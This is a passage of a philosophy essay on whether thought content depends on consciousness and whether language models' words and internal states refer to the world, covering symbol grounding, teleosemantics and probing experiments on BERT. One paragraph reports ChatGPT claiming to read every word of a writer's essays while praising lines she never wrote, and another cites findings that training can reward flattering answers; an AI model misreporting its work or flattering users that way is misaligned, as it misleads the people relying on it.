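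Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about arithmetic. Let N be a number too large for anyone to calculate with, and define "quus", written ⊕, as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than N

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Ava has done or could do fits quus as well as plus, so it is hard to say what makes plus, rather than quus, the function she is thinking about.

Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets out the argument that Horgan, Tienson and George Graham build on these puzzles. In outline:

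1. There are determinate facts about what people think.
2. Physical facts, including facts about causes, functions and behaviour, do not settle what people think.
3. If physical facts do not settle it, only the experience of thinking can.
4. So the experience of thinking settles what people think.

The first premise seems obvious to Horgan and Tienson, who say that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts. Pautz replies that beliefs about what is in front of us might be determinate while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are not. He also doubts that introspection can settle the matter, because people who shared our sensations and behaviour but lacked any special feeling of thinking would be just as confident that their thoughts were determinate, and by Horgan's own theory they would be wrong. Still, anyone who understands Quine's puzzle can tell rabbits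 from rabbit parts, which would be hard to explain if nobody ever thought about one and not the other.

The second premise is less secure. Pautz thinks physicalist theories of content have a dismal record, but he points out that defenders of the argument neither rule out all such theories in principle nor refute them one by one. Also, if thoughts have determinate content and no physical fact settles it, then physicalism is false. Graham, Horgan and Tienson accept that their position might amount to dualism, but a physicalist can take this as a reason to reject the premise.

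Pautz offers two alternatives to the third premise. Intentionality might be a basic feature of the world that needs no explanation. Or sensory experience, together with the causal role of a person's states, might settle what she thinks without any extra feeling of thinking. Pautz prefers the second view, which still makes determinate content depend on consciousness, so refuting this argument would not refute every version of the thesis.

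### Whether experience does any better

Horgan and Tienson have some evidence that thinking has a feeling of its own. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can refer to relatives who visit or to going to see relatives, and they say the two readings feel different even when the sounds are the same. Critics attribute the difference to imagery. The philosopher Robert Wilson reported in 2003 that he had the thought that George Bush was president while picturing one of Bush's speeches, then had it again with no distinctive feeling.

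Even if thoughts have their own feelings, it is unclear how a feeling could make a thought be about rabbits. Pautz imagines a man called Elmer who has one feeling when he says "There's a rabbit" and another when he says "There's an undetached rabbit part". If the two feelings were swapped but his sensations and behaviour stayed the same, Elmer would still look at the whole animal, say "rabbit" and insist he meant all of it. Yet if the feeling determines the content, he would be thinking about a rabbit part, which Pautz finds absurd. In another case, a baby has, for a few seconds, the feeling that goes with thinking that two plus two is four. The baby cannot count, so it is hard to believe it has that thought.

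Defenders can reply that these cases are impossible. Horgan and Tienson say that a feeling determines a thought only in a creature with a rich enough network of other states. Pautz asks why that should be so. If the feeling of thinking consists in a state's causal role, the baby cannot have it, but then the causal facts determine the content, so the second premise is false. If the feeling is something extra, there must be a law with no further explanation that connects it to plus and not to quus.

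It is especially hard to see how a feeling could rule out quus. The experience of adding two numbers is over in a moment, and nothing in it seems to concern sums too large for anyone to do. Horowitz argues that phenomenal properties relate to what they represent much as words do, and need interpretation too. Galen Strawson, who defends the thesis, asks how experience can make content determinate and answers that "it just can."

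Mendelovici accepts the strong claim but thinks the experience of thinking is too thin to supply all the content we ordinarily attribute to thoughts. She concludes that much of this content is not, strictly speaking, intentional. If she is right about experience, it cannot make the content of thoughts determinate in the way the argument from indeterminacy requires. The puzzles show a gap in existing physical theories, but nobody has explained how consciousness would fill it.

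### Unconscious beliefs

Ava keeps her belief about Paris while she sleeps, even though nothing in her experience is about Paris then. Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* describes four ways to deal with such beliefs.

Searle says that an unconscious belief has its content because of the conscious thought it could produce. This works well for a belief about Paris, but less well for people who do not know what they really believe. A man might sincerely think that women are as capable as men whenever he considers the question, yet ignore every woman who applies for a job. Christopher Peacocke used a case like this to argue that a belief requires the right behaviour as well as the right conscious thoughts.

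Horgan and Brian Loar appeal to inferences instead. Suppose Ava consciously thinks that if it is raining, her washing is getting wet. If an unconscious state then leads her to think that her washing is getting wet, that state is the belief that it is raining. This account handles the case of the sexist man better, because an unconscious belief can affect his conscious judgments about particular applicants even if he never consciously thinks it.

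Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about the person's experiences and physical states. This avoids an endless regress because the interpreter's own conscious thoughts need no interpretation. But a perfectly rational interpreter must have grounds for choosing one content over another. If those grounds are facts about Ava's brain and behaviour, then those facts seem to give her belief its content, whether or not an interpreter could exist.

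Strawson and Mendelovici take the last option, which is to deny that unconscious beliefs have content. They hold that Ava is merely disposed to have conscious thoughts about Paris. Their disagreement with Searle may be partly verbal, since he also explains her belief by such a disposition. Unconscious beliefs are not a decisive objection to the view that aboutness depends on consciousness, because its defenders can usually connect these beliefs with conscious thought.

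### Perception without awareness

Processing that never becomes conscious is harder to accommodate. When Ava reaches for her cup, the dorsal stream, a pathway in her brain, helps guide her hand. States in this pathway can register the cup's location and size without being conscious. If they register the cup as closer than it is, her hand will close too soon. These states do not seem to be dispositions to think anything.

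Searle and Mendelovici deny that the seemingly unconscious states that guide a hand to a cup have content. Mendelovici thinks this takes nothing away from cognitive science, because everyone can agree that the states track the cup, guide the hand and have no feeling, and that it is useful to treat them *as if* they represented something. David Bourget and David Pitt suggest instead that some of these states may be conscious without our being aware of it, which would be very hard to test. Others say that unconscious processing has content because it belongs to a system that also has conscious states. Bourget observes that low-level visual systems do not seem to represent anything when we imagine them outside the organism.

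Bourget's intuition may only arise because an isolated visual system has no beliefs. The as-if reply is also weaker than it looks. "Her hand closed too soon because her brain misjudged the distance" explains Ava's failure in much the same way as "She took an umbrella because she wrongly thought it was raining" explains why she carried one on a dry day. If only one of these kinds of content is real, the difference must lie in something other than how well each explains behaviour.

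In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious states count as mental. They can stop calling these states "mental" and keep their explanations. In 1995, Martin Davies proposed as a compromise that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality, while cognitive scientists study other kinds that do not depend on consciousness. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open which kind of intentionality a belief needs.

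### Copying hieroglyphs

Even if content requires consciousness, consciousness might not be enough to give a system's words meaning. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but doesn't know what the signs mean, though an Egyptologist would. Krzanowski concludes that a language model could be conscious and pursue goals without its sentences meaning anything to it.

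Krzanowski argues that the copier lacks a commitment to the truth of what the signs express. A system that understands can be right or wrong by its own standards, is sensitive to errors and responds to reasons. He argues that current language models lack this commitment because they only optimise probabilities, but allows that some functional organisation might in principle produce it. This part of his argument does not depend on consciousness, and he infers too quickly what a network does from the objective used to train it.

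The example of the copier shows less than Krzanowski suggests. She may not know what a bird-shaped sign means, but she can see that it is shaped like a bird and believe that her pen is running dry, so she is not a conscious being whose states lack content. Horgan and Tienson could add that she lacks the experience of *understanding* the signs, the kind they think matters here. The example does support the narrower point that if a language model had experiences while processing a sentence about rain, they might have nothing to do with rain, just as the man in Searle's room is conscious but does not know what his Chinese answers mean.

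### Machines with and without experience

If the moderate or strong claim is true, a machine has original content only if it is conscious. Good behaviour, sensors and a history of training would not be enough. The accounts of Ava's unconscious beliefs would not apply to a machine without experience, because Searle, Horgan and Loar explain such beliefs by their connections with her conscious thoughts. Kriegel's ideal interpreter could attribute content to the machine's states, but Kriegel uses the same account for words and pictures, so this content would be derived. Combined with Lerchner's conclusion that no program can produce consciousness, either claim would imply that no program can produce original content.

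The thesis does not by itself rule out content in machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that consciousness might itself consist in functional roles or in tracking the environment. A machine could then be conscious and have content for the same reasons. But if Pautz is right that sensory experience is the source of determinate content, a conscious machine without sensory experience would still lack determinate content.

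As the encyclopedia defines them, the three claims concern only intentional states that actually exist, so their defenders can allow that other kinds are possible. To show in advance that no machine could have content without experience, they would need to rule out those other kinds. The argument from indeterminacy does not rule them out, and unconscious perception gives some reason to think that people already have mental states with content but no experience.

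If aboutness does not depend on consciousness, whether a machine has content and whether it is conscious are separate questions. A machine that felt nothing could have beliefs about the weather if it met the other requirements for belief. Another machine might have experiences even though the sentences it produced meant nothing to it. Investigators could study what a machine's states are about without first finding out whether it is conscious.

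## Whether language models refer to the world

### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990, Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the learner as stuck on a merry-go-round of symbols. Harnad thought that a computer that manipulates symbols is in the same position. The *symbol grounding problem* is the problem of connecting the computer's symbols with what they stand for.

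Harnad's worry resembles Searle's, but he asked what could make symbols meaningful in themselves rather than whether anyone understands them, and he expected to find a solution. He proposed connecting a system's basic symbols to its sensors. Some inner states would preserve the shape of what reaches the sensors, and others would register only the features that distinguish one category from another. A system that could already recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a definition. According to *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), analyses of dictionaries suggest that people who had learned as few as 1,000 words directly could in principle learn the rest from definitions.

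In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a condition that any solution to the symbol grounding problem must meet. Designers may not build meanings into the system, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside. The system may use only its own abilities, such as perception and calculation. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposals and concluded that none met this condition. It is very demanding, since even children learn words from people who already know them. But there is a good reason for it. If a machine's states have content only because a person supplied it, that content is derived.

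Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on different islands. The octopus has never seen the things they discuss, such as coconuts, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between language and something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that nobody could learn this relation from the signals alone.

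They also predicted that the octopus would fail if one of the castaways asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction but not the argument, because a system with no connection to coconuts could still give a good answer about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

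When a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", we can ask whether that *sentence* refers to Madrid, as the same sentence in an atlas does. We can also ask whether any *state inside the model* is about Madrid. An atlas has meaningful sentences but no relevant inner states, while a frog has no words but may have states about flies. So knowing whether a model's words refer does not settle what its states are about, and whether the model believes anything depends on those states.

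### Borrowing a name

People often refer to things they have never encountered. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The name refers to Peano because a chain of speakers connects her use of it to him, even though her only belief about him is wrong.

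Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that language models can borrow names in the same way. The words in a model's training text have histories of meaningful use, and on this view those histories are enough to connect them with Peano or Madrid. Bender and Koller, by contrast, had assumed that a model receives only the forms of words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar argument by Steffen Koch, who limits it to proper names and some general terms. Cappelen and Dever had proposed in 2021 that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training.

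These views build on Kripke's account of names, but Kripke thought that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark has not borrowed it in this sense. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, because most speakers could not describe it. They admit they cannot show that language models have it, but they see no clear argument that models could not.

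### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is such an argument:

1. A system's outputs have literal meanings only if the system has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meanings.

This goes further than Searle, who was happy to say that a computer's output has derived meaning.

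Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning requires intentions, starting with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would say that her remark is false, although it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. If so, what "bat" means here depends on what Sita has in mind. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" may concern a car or footwear, depending on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing Malik with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

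They then extend the point to every expression. Any string of sounds or marks could have meant anything, so a speaker has to intend to follow one set of conventions rather than another. This intention can be implicit, so she does not have to think about conventions, which small children cannot do. For example, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she says "bat".

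Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models lack even implicit intentions. The tokens that a model processes are often fragments of words with no meaning of their own. The sequence b-a-t gets the same vector, or list of numbers, in a story about caves as in a report on cricket. Engineers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in the network indicates that its vectors stand for words. Training also rewards only the prediction of tokens. When someone asks Sita for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she uses her beliefs about the two places and the F train, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the model uses only statistics about which tokens follow which.

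Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an explanation of how people still learn things from chatbots. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by could read it by pretending that an English speaker had written it. They call a meaning that someone attributes in this way an *ersatz meaning*. When a chatbot outputs "Bats are mammals that can fly", its user takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading makes the sentence relevant and probably true.

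The claim that a language model has one vector for each token is correct only for the first step of its processing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) explains that the network then adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens around it. "Bat" near "cave" ends up with a different vector from "bat" near "wicket", and the paper cites studies that found distinct word senses in such vectors. The same point weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection to Cappelen and Dever. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that a model that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score might refer to a famous boxer, because it has one vector for the name. But the context could produce different vectors for the two men.

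The other reasons are not decisive either. A network's design could suit either proteins or words, and training could still give a particular network states that concern words. Describing a model as calculating with vectors does not rule out that it has information about Jackson Heights, just as describing Sita's neurons would not rule out that she does. To find out whether the model has this information, someone would have to examine what the vectors do.

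### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's words can be meaningful whether or not the chatbot has intentions. Their best evidence comes from human mistakes. Suppose a woman in a quiz means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by accident. Her answer is still meaningful, but it is false, so she loses the point. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly say that he was following the doctor's instructions.

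Stone and Stojnić draw on psychological models of speech. When a speaker wants to express a concept, several related words in her memory become active, and she usually says the most active one. If that is the wrong word, she may say "tennis bat" when she means "tennis racket". On their view, the word she utters depends on which stored item was selected, whatever she intended. What that item means depends on its history. "Racket", the sports equipment, comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket", the noise, began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Anyone who names an aardvark Napoleon has coined a new word that is spelled like the existing name.

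A language model learns its words from text with this kind of history, and its processing selects among them. Waves that happen to leave the shape of a word on a beach do not produce a word, because they do not select among words. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it does not intend to follow the rules of chess.

They add that critics of chatbots need these meanings too. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it was reading every word, but it praised lines she had never written. If its output was meaningless, it could not have been false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the output would have been false if a person had written it, and that Guinzburg naturally read it that way. So the example shows how hard it is to avoid attributing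 meaning to a chatbot's words, but not that the attribution is literally true.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Stone and Stojnić can agree that Sita said something false about the cricket bat, because the word she selected was the one for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye identify her implicit intention by the concept that explains her words, and such an intention is not very different from a selected item in memory. On either account, something inside the speaker must distinguish one "bat" from the other. The studies of word senses suggest that language models meet this condition, so it is hard to accept that all their outputs are meaningless.

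Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar". On their account, a simple program that stitched together passages from other people's writing would also produce meaningful sentences. The words would get their meanings from the conventions of human speakers, so this is still derived intentionality, and it gives no reason to think that a model believes Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### Names that a model makes up

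If a model's words get their meanings from its training text, it is hard to explain how a new name could have a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They then imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another one at random. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is meaningful, even though nobody may have written it before, because the name comes from meaningful text and the program preserves the structure of the sentence.

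Language models do something more complicated, but Lederman and Mahowald think the explanation is similar. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which of the two it was trained on. Even its new sentences could therefore have derived meaning, as the philosopher Jessica Pepp also argued in 2025.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is not really sensitive to meaning. If a community wrote the same sentences as we do but meant very different things by them, a model trained on its writing would end up with the same weights. That is true, but defenders of inherited reference can accept it. Ava and her counterpart on Twin Earth also have the same inner states, but their word "water" refers to different liquids.

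Names that a model coins are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald describe asking GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe his or her life. GPT-4 produced "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text. In another version of the task, a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they did not yet exist.

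Lederman and Mahowald consider whether someone else's intentions could explain the reference, and find a difficulty with each candidate:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models that never had such training could probably coin names too.
- **The model's makers.** The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But another team might have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its names would seem to refer equally well.
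- **The user.** A random process could happen to produce the same prompt, with no intention behind it.
- **The reader.** Suppose that frogs evolved to croak something that sounded like "rain" on nights before wet days. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croaks, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

If the model had intentions of its own, they would explain the reference, and an interpretationist might credit it with them. Stone and Stojnić doubt that the reference depends on anyone's intentions. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre instead. On their view, the text is still about Robespierre.

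Some people will disagree about the friend, who might instead be saying false things about Barras, as Lucy did about Peano. But Lucy used a name that already referred to someone. If a new name stands for whoever fits a description, it needs only a description whose words have meaning, and those words can get their meanings from the training text. "Marion Starlight" is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had intentions. The picture is more interesting because, if a model keeps using the names correctly as it alters the picture, something inside it must keep track of which name goes with which part.

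### How text could give inner states content

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, argues that a language model's inner states can be about things outside language, regardless of how people interpret its outputs. The paper renames Harnad's symbol grounding problem the "vector grounding problem" because these models operate on vectors rather than the symbols older programs used.

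"Grounding" has several meanings, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate. An inner state for *dog* might have a connection with:

- dogs themselves (*referential* grounding)
- a stored image of a dog (*sensorimotor* grounding)
- other words, such as "pet" and "furry" (*relational* grounding)
- what another speaker means by "dog" (*communicative* grounding)
- facts about dogs in a database (*epistemic* grounding)

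Only referential grounding connects the state to dogs. A stored image is another representation, so Harnad's proposal does not explain what makes the image an image of a dog.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantics to give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

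Information about the world can reach a language model indirectly. People write about rain partly because they have seen it, so their writing contains information about where and when it rains, and training on that writing passes some of this information on to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a later post on The Brains Blog that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. They concede that a language model differs substantially from an animal in depending completely on such indirect links.

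Their main argument that models also meet the selection condition concerns the training that comes after text prediction, when developers reward accurate answers. Suppose a model has a state S that makes it more likely to answer "Bergen" when someone asks whether Bergen or Oslo gets more rain. Trainers who have checked the weather records reward that answer because Bergen is rainier, and the reward strengthens S. S then persists because it carries information about rainfall, which gives it the function of carrying that information. This also allows for error, since S would misrepresent the weather if the climate changed and Oslo became the rainier city.

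They argue more cautiously that predicting text might sometimes be enough by itself. It might be enough, for example, when a model learns to predict moves in a board game and develops states that track the position of the pieces. They do not claim that any of this gives a model understanding, a mind or consciousness. Even if they are right, S might be more like a state of early vision than like Ava's belief about the weather.

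### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, because a model trained only on text can meet both of their conditions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that neither sensory input nor a body is enough to make a model's states refer to the world. A model trained on camera images might end up with states that track only patterns in the pixels. A body need not change the model's states at all. Suppose a user tells a robot to fetch a cup. A language model turns the request into a command to grasp the cup, and a separate program finds the cup and moves the arm. Connecting the language model to the robot has not changed the model's states. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a connection to the world matters only if it has helped to shape the model's states, which is a problem for a simple version of the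 robot reply.

Some newer robots use models trained on images and language together with records of the robot's bodily states and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Some of the models' internal states may persist because they help the robot choose movements that succeed. If a state registers where a cup is and leads the gripper to close around it, the state's connection with the cup does not depend on anything people have written about cups. A body is not strictly necessary on this account, but acting through one during training can provide a much more direct connection with the world.

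### Who decides what counts as success

Trainers decide which of a chatbot's answers to reward, and some critics think this undermines the argument. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that a chatbot derives its connection with the world from the people who rate it. It succeeds in training if they find its language adequate, whereas a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks of its performance. He also argues that teleosemantic theories lose their power to explain when philosophers extend them from feeding and fleeing to chatbots.

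Wojciech Kryszak makes a similar objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also tune simple automatic controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady temperature. He asks why, if people judge success in both cases, the language model should have content of its own when the controller does not.

Content is not derived simply because people judge success. A teacher may mark Ava's geography homework, but the beliefs Ava forms about Bergen are still her own. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has very simple content, since they do not think content requires a mind.

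A more serious difficulty is that trainers reward what they think is true. If they had never checked the records and wrongly believed that Oslo was rainier, they would have rewarded "Oslo", and training would have strengthened whatever state produced that answer. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people often prefer a convincing answer that supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it. So state S may mean only that people will approve of the answer "Bergen", not that Bergen is rainier. This is the problem of the frog and the fly again, because true answers and popular answers usually coincide and training may not distinguish between them.

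The difficulty is smaller when success depends less on opinion. Developers can train a model to write software by rewarding it only when the software passes a set of tests. People have to write the tests, but whether the software then passes doesn't depend on what they think of it. The same is true when a robot is trained to pick up a cup, since it either picks the cup up or drops it. Such training also comes closer to meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because the robot learns from what happens to the cup rather than from a message sent by someone who already knows what "cup" means. The case for original content is therefore better for a model's states about code, or a robot's states about cups, than for a chatbot's states about the weather in Bergen.

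Cojocariu's deeper objection is that an organism connects with the world before it has any language. A cat tracks a mouse without words, and a child has met cats and felt something about them before she learns what to call them. He thinks language only coordinates with this earlier connection, which a model trained on text never had. He adds that every attempt to say what grounding consists in produces another description, which is not itself grounding.

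That last point proves too little, because a description of digestion can correctly state what a stomach has to do even though it digests nothing. His claim about organisms is more substantial, but he holds that grounding is an achievement of *experience*, so anyone who thinks that states can have content without experience will not accept it. Cojocariu also concludes that no evaluation in language could distinguish real grounding from sufficient mastery of language. This is plausible if the evaluation consists only of talking to the model, but investigators can also examine its internal workings.

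### Which part of an agent has the content

Many current systems consist of more than one network. An agent may combine several language models with stored notes, a search tool and a program that runs code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. It could be the underlying model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system or a process that extends over many steps.

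Suppose an agent is repairing a website. It discovers that the login page fails on phones, writes this down in a file and stops for the night. When it starts again the next morning, it reads the note and fixes the page. The model's weights have not changed and contain nothing about this website, and the activations that registered the fault are gone. Only an English sentence carried the information overnight, and on its own that sentence has only derived meaning.

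Whether the file belongs to the agent's memory is debatable, as with Otto's notebook. Either way, the note can guide the repair only if some state of the model responds to it appropriately, and the case for original content has to start with that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways, depending on their histories and what they do in the larger system.

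They also think that a model's content may not match human concepts. Training favours whatever internal states help with prediction, reward or control, and these may divide up the world differently from any human language. A state that becomes active in conversations about rain might track a mixture of wet weather, cancelled plans and low spirits that English has no word for. It could still be about the world, but "rain" would be only a rough translation of its content.

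## What a test of implementation would have to show

Investigators can measure or change any number in an artificial network, which nobody can do with Ava's neurons. But they still need to know which findings would show that a state inside the network is about rain.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) turns three widely accepted philosophical criteria for representation into experiments on language models. An inner state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Original content requires more than meeting these criteria, and some versions of the experiments are far too easy to pass.

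### Five conditions

Until someone says which state is supposed to be about rain, there is nothing to test. The claim needs *a named vehicle that carries the information*. In a language model, this might be the list of numbers, h, that one layer of the network computes at a particular word. Harding tests for information by training a probe, a small separate program that guesses the property from h. If the probe also guesses well on texts outside its own training set, h carries information about the property. The amount is

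I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. A property that half of all texts have carries an uncertainty of one bit. A probe's expected error, measured in bits, is never below H(Z | h), so an error of 0.1 bits shows that h carries at least 0.9 bits about the property. This condition rules out the bare claim that "the whole system" understands, which leaves open what in the system has the content.

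*The system must also use the information.* The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree does nothing with it. To find out whether the system uses the information, investigators change the vehicle and check whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect if the vehicle had the supposed content. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, and someone erases the information about whether the subject is singular. The model should then give the two verbs about equal probabilities. If it gives "was" 99% instead, the intervention has damaged something else.

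A thermostat meets both of these conditions, since its sensor carries information about the temperature and the heating depends on it. But if the sensor reads too high, that is a mistake only because people built it to measure temperature. Original content requires *a standard of correctness that no interpreter supplies*. Millière and Buckner point out that probes and interventions cannot establish that such a standard exists. They can show that a state carries information and has effects, but not that it is supposed to indicate anything. A theory of content has to provide the standard. If the theory appeals to history, as in the case of the two identical networks, the evidence will be in the training records.

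A system can also fail without having false content. A quiz contestant who says "rats" when she means "cats" has no false belief about rats. A failure counts as misrepresentation only if it occurs because the vehicle has the wrong value. Harding's test is to set the vehicle to the right value, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the output improves. Millière and Buckner add that the test makes sense only after a theory has settled which value is right.

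The last condition is that *the mapping from vehicle to content must not be so flexible that any system would pass*, as Putnam's rock did. A probe is also a mapping, and a very large one might itself compute the property from traces of the original words. Harding suggests using linear probes, which only weight and add the numbers in h, and keeping them no bigger than necessary. The probe is meant to stand in for the way the rest of the network reads the state.

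### The keys to the cabinet

Millière and Buckner work through an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers call that noun an *attractor* because it can pull a model towards "is". If a model makes that mistake, one hypothesis is that some state inside it registered the subject as singular.

An imaginary model whose state has only two numbers shows how to test this. A linear probe gives the probability that the subject is plural as

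p(plural) = σ(θ · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Say that training the probe has produced the weights θ = (2, 1), and that the model's state is h = (−2, 1). Then θ · h = −3, and the probe gives "plural" a probability of only 5%. To erase the information, investigators remove the part of h that lies along θ:

h′ = h − (θ · h / θ · θ) θ = (−2, 1) + 0.6 × (2, 1) = (−0.8, 1.6)

To correct the state, they move it the same distance again.

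| State | h | θ · h | Probability of "plural" | Reading along (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−2, 1) | −3 | 5% | −4 |
| Erased | (−0.8, 1.6) | 0 | 50% | −4 |
| Corrected | (0.4, 2.2) | 3 | 95% | −4 |

The last column represents another property, such as tense, that a second probe reads in a different direction. It stays the same throughout, so the interventions have changed number but not tense. If the model favors neither "is" nor "are" after the erasure, and produces "are" after the correction, the mistake probably came from a wrong value for number. Real properties are seldom this easy to separate. Harding warns that erasing number could also disrupt the state's information about sentence structure, in which case a worse output would prove little.

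In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues carried out the erasure on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. BERT's state at each word is a list of 768 numbers. They removed one direction after another from this state until no linear probe could recover whether the word was singular or plural. BERT then did worse at choosing between pairs such as "goes" and "go", and the drop in performance matched the loss of information in later layers.

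Lasri and colleagues found that erasing directions learned from verbs did not harm BERT's performance when they applied the erasure to nouns, and neither did erasing directions learned from nouns when they applied it to verbs. This is good evidence that the erasure was not simply damaging the network. It also means that BERT had separate encodings of "plural" for nouns and verbs, rather than a single state for both. Erasing number at the subject hurt performance only up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, and erasing it at the verb hurt performance only after the ninth, so the information had moved from the subject to the verb in between.

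An earlier experiment, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), examined the mistakes of a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. In one set of tests, probes on this memory identified the right grammatical number 91% of the time in sentences where the network went on to prefer the right verb, but only 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. In the latter sentences, the probes did worse than chance just after the attractor. This suggests that the memory sometimes held the wrong number, although Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the information about number had been lost. When they used the probes to adjust the memory just after the subject, the network chose the right verb much more often.

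These experiments come close to meeting the conditions on use and error. Whether they also show a standard of correctness depends on the theory of content. Training preserves a state that tracks grammatical number because subjects and verbs agree in what people write, so a teleosemanticist could accept that the state has the function of registering a plural subject. Its content would then be about a piece of text rather than about keys.

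Even so, as with the frog and the fly, the content could be *the subject is plural* or *a plural verb is coming*. The two nearly always go together, except where a writer has made a mistake. Neander would presumably favour the first, since the state responds to the subject, and Millikan the second, since the verb's arrival explains why relying on the state worked. No probe or erasure can show which is right.

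Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a state might represent grammatical number for choosing verbs but not for translation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful for explaining what a model does. The objection matters most for belief, because Ava's belief that it is raining is not confined to one task. The same paper drops the misrepresentation criterion because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That may be a good reason not to require an actual error before saying that a state represents something. But a state that *could* not be wrong would be no more a representation than a tree ring is, so experiments that correct errors are still among the most informative.

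### A network trained on Othello

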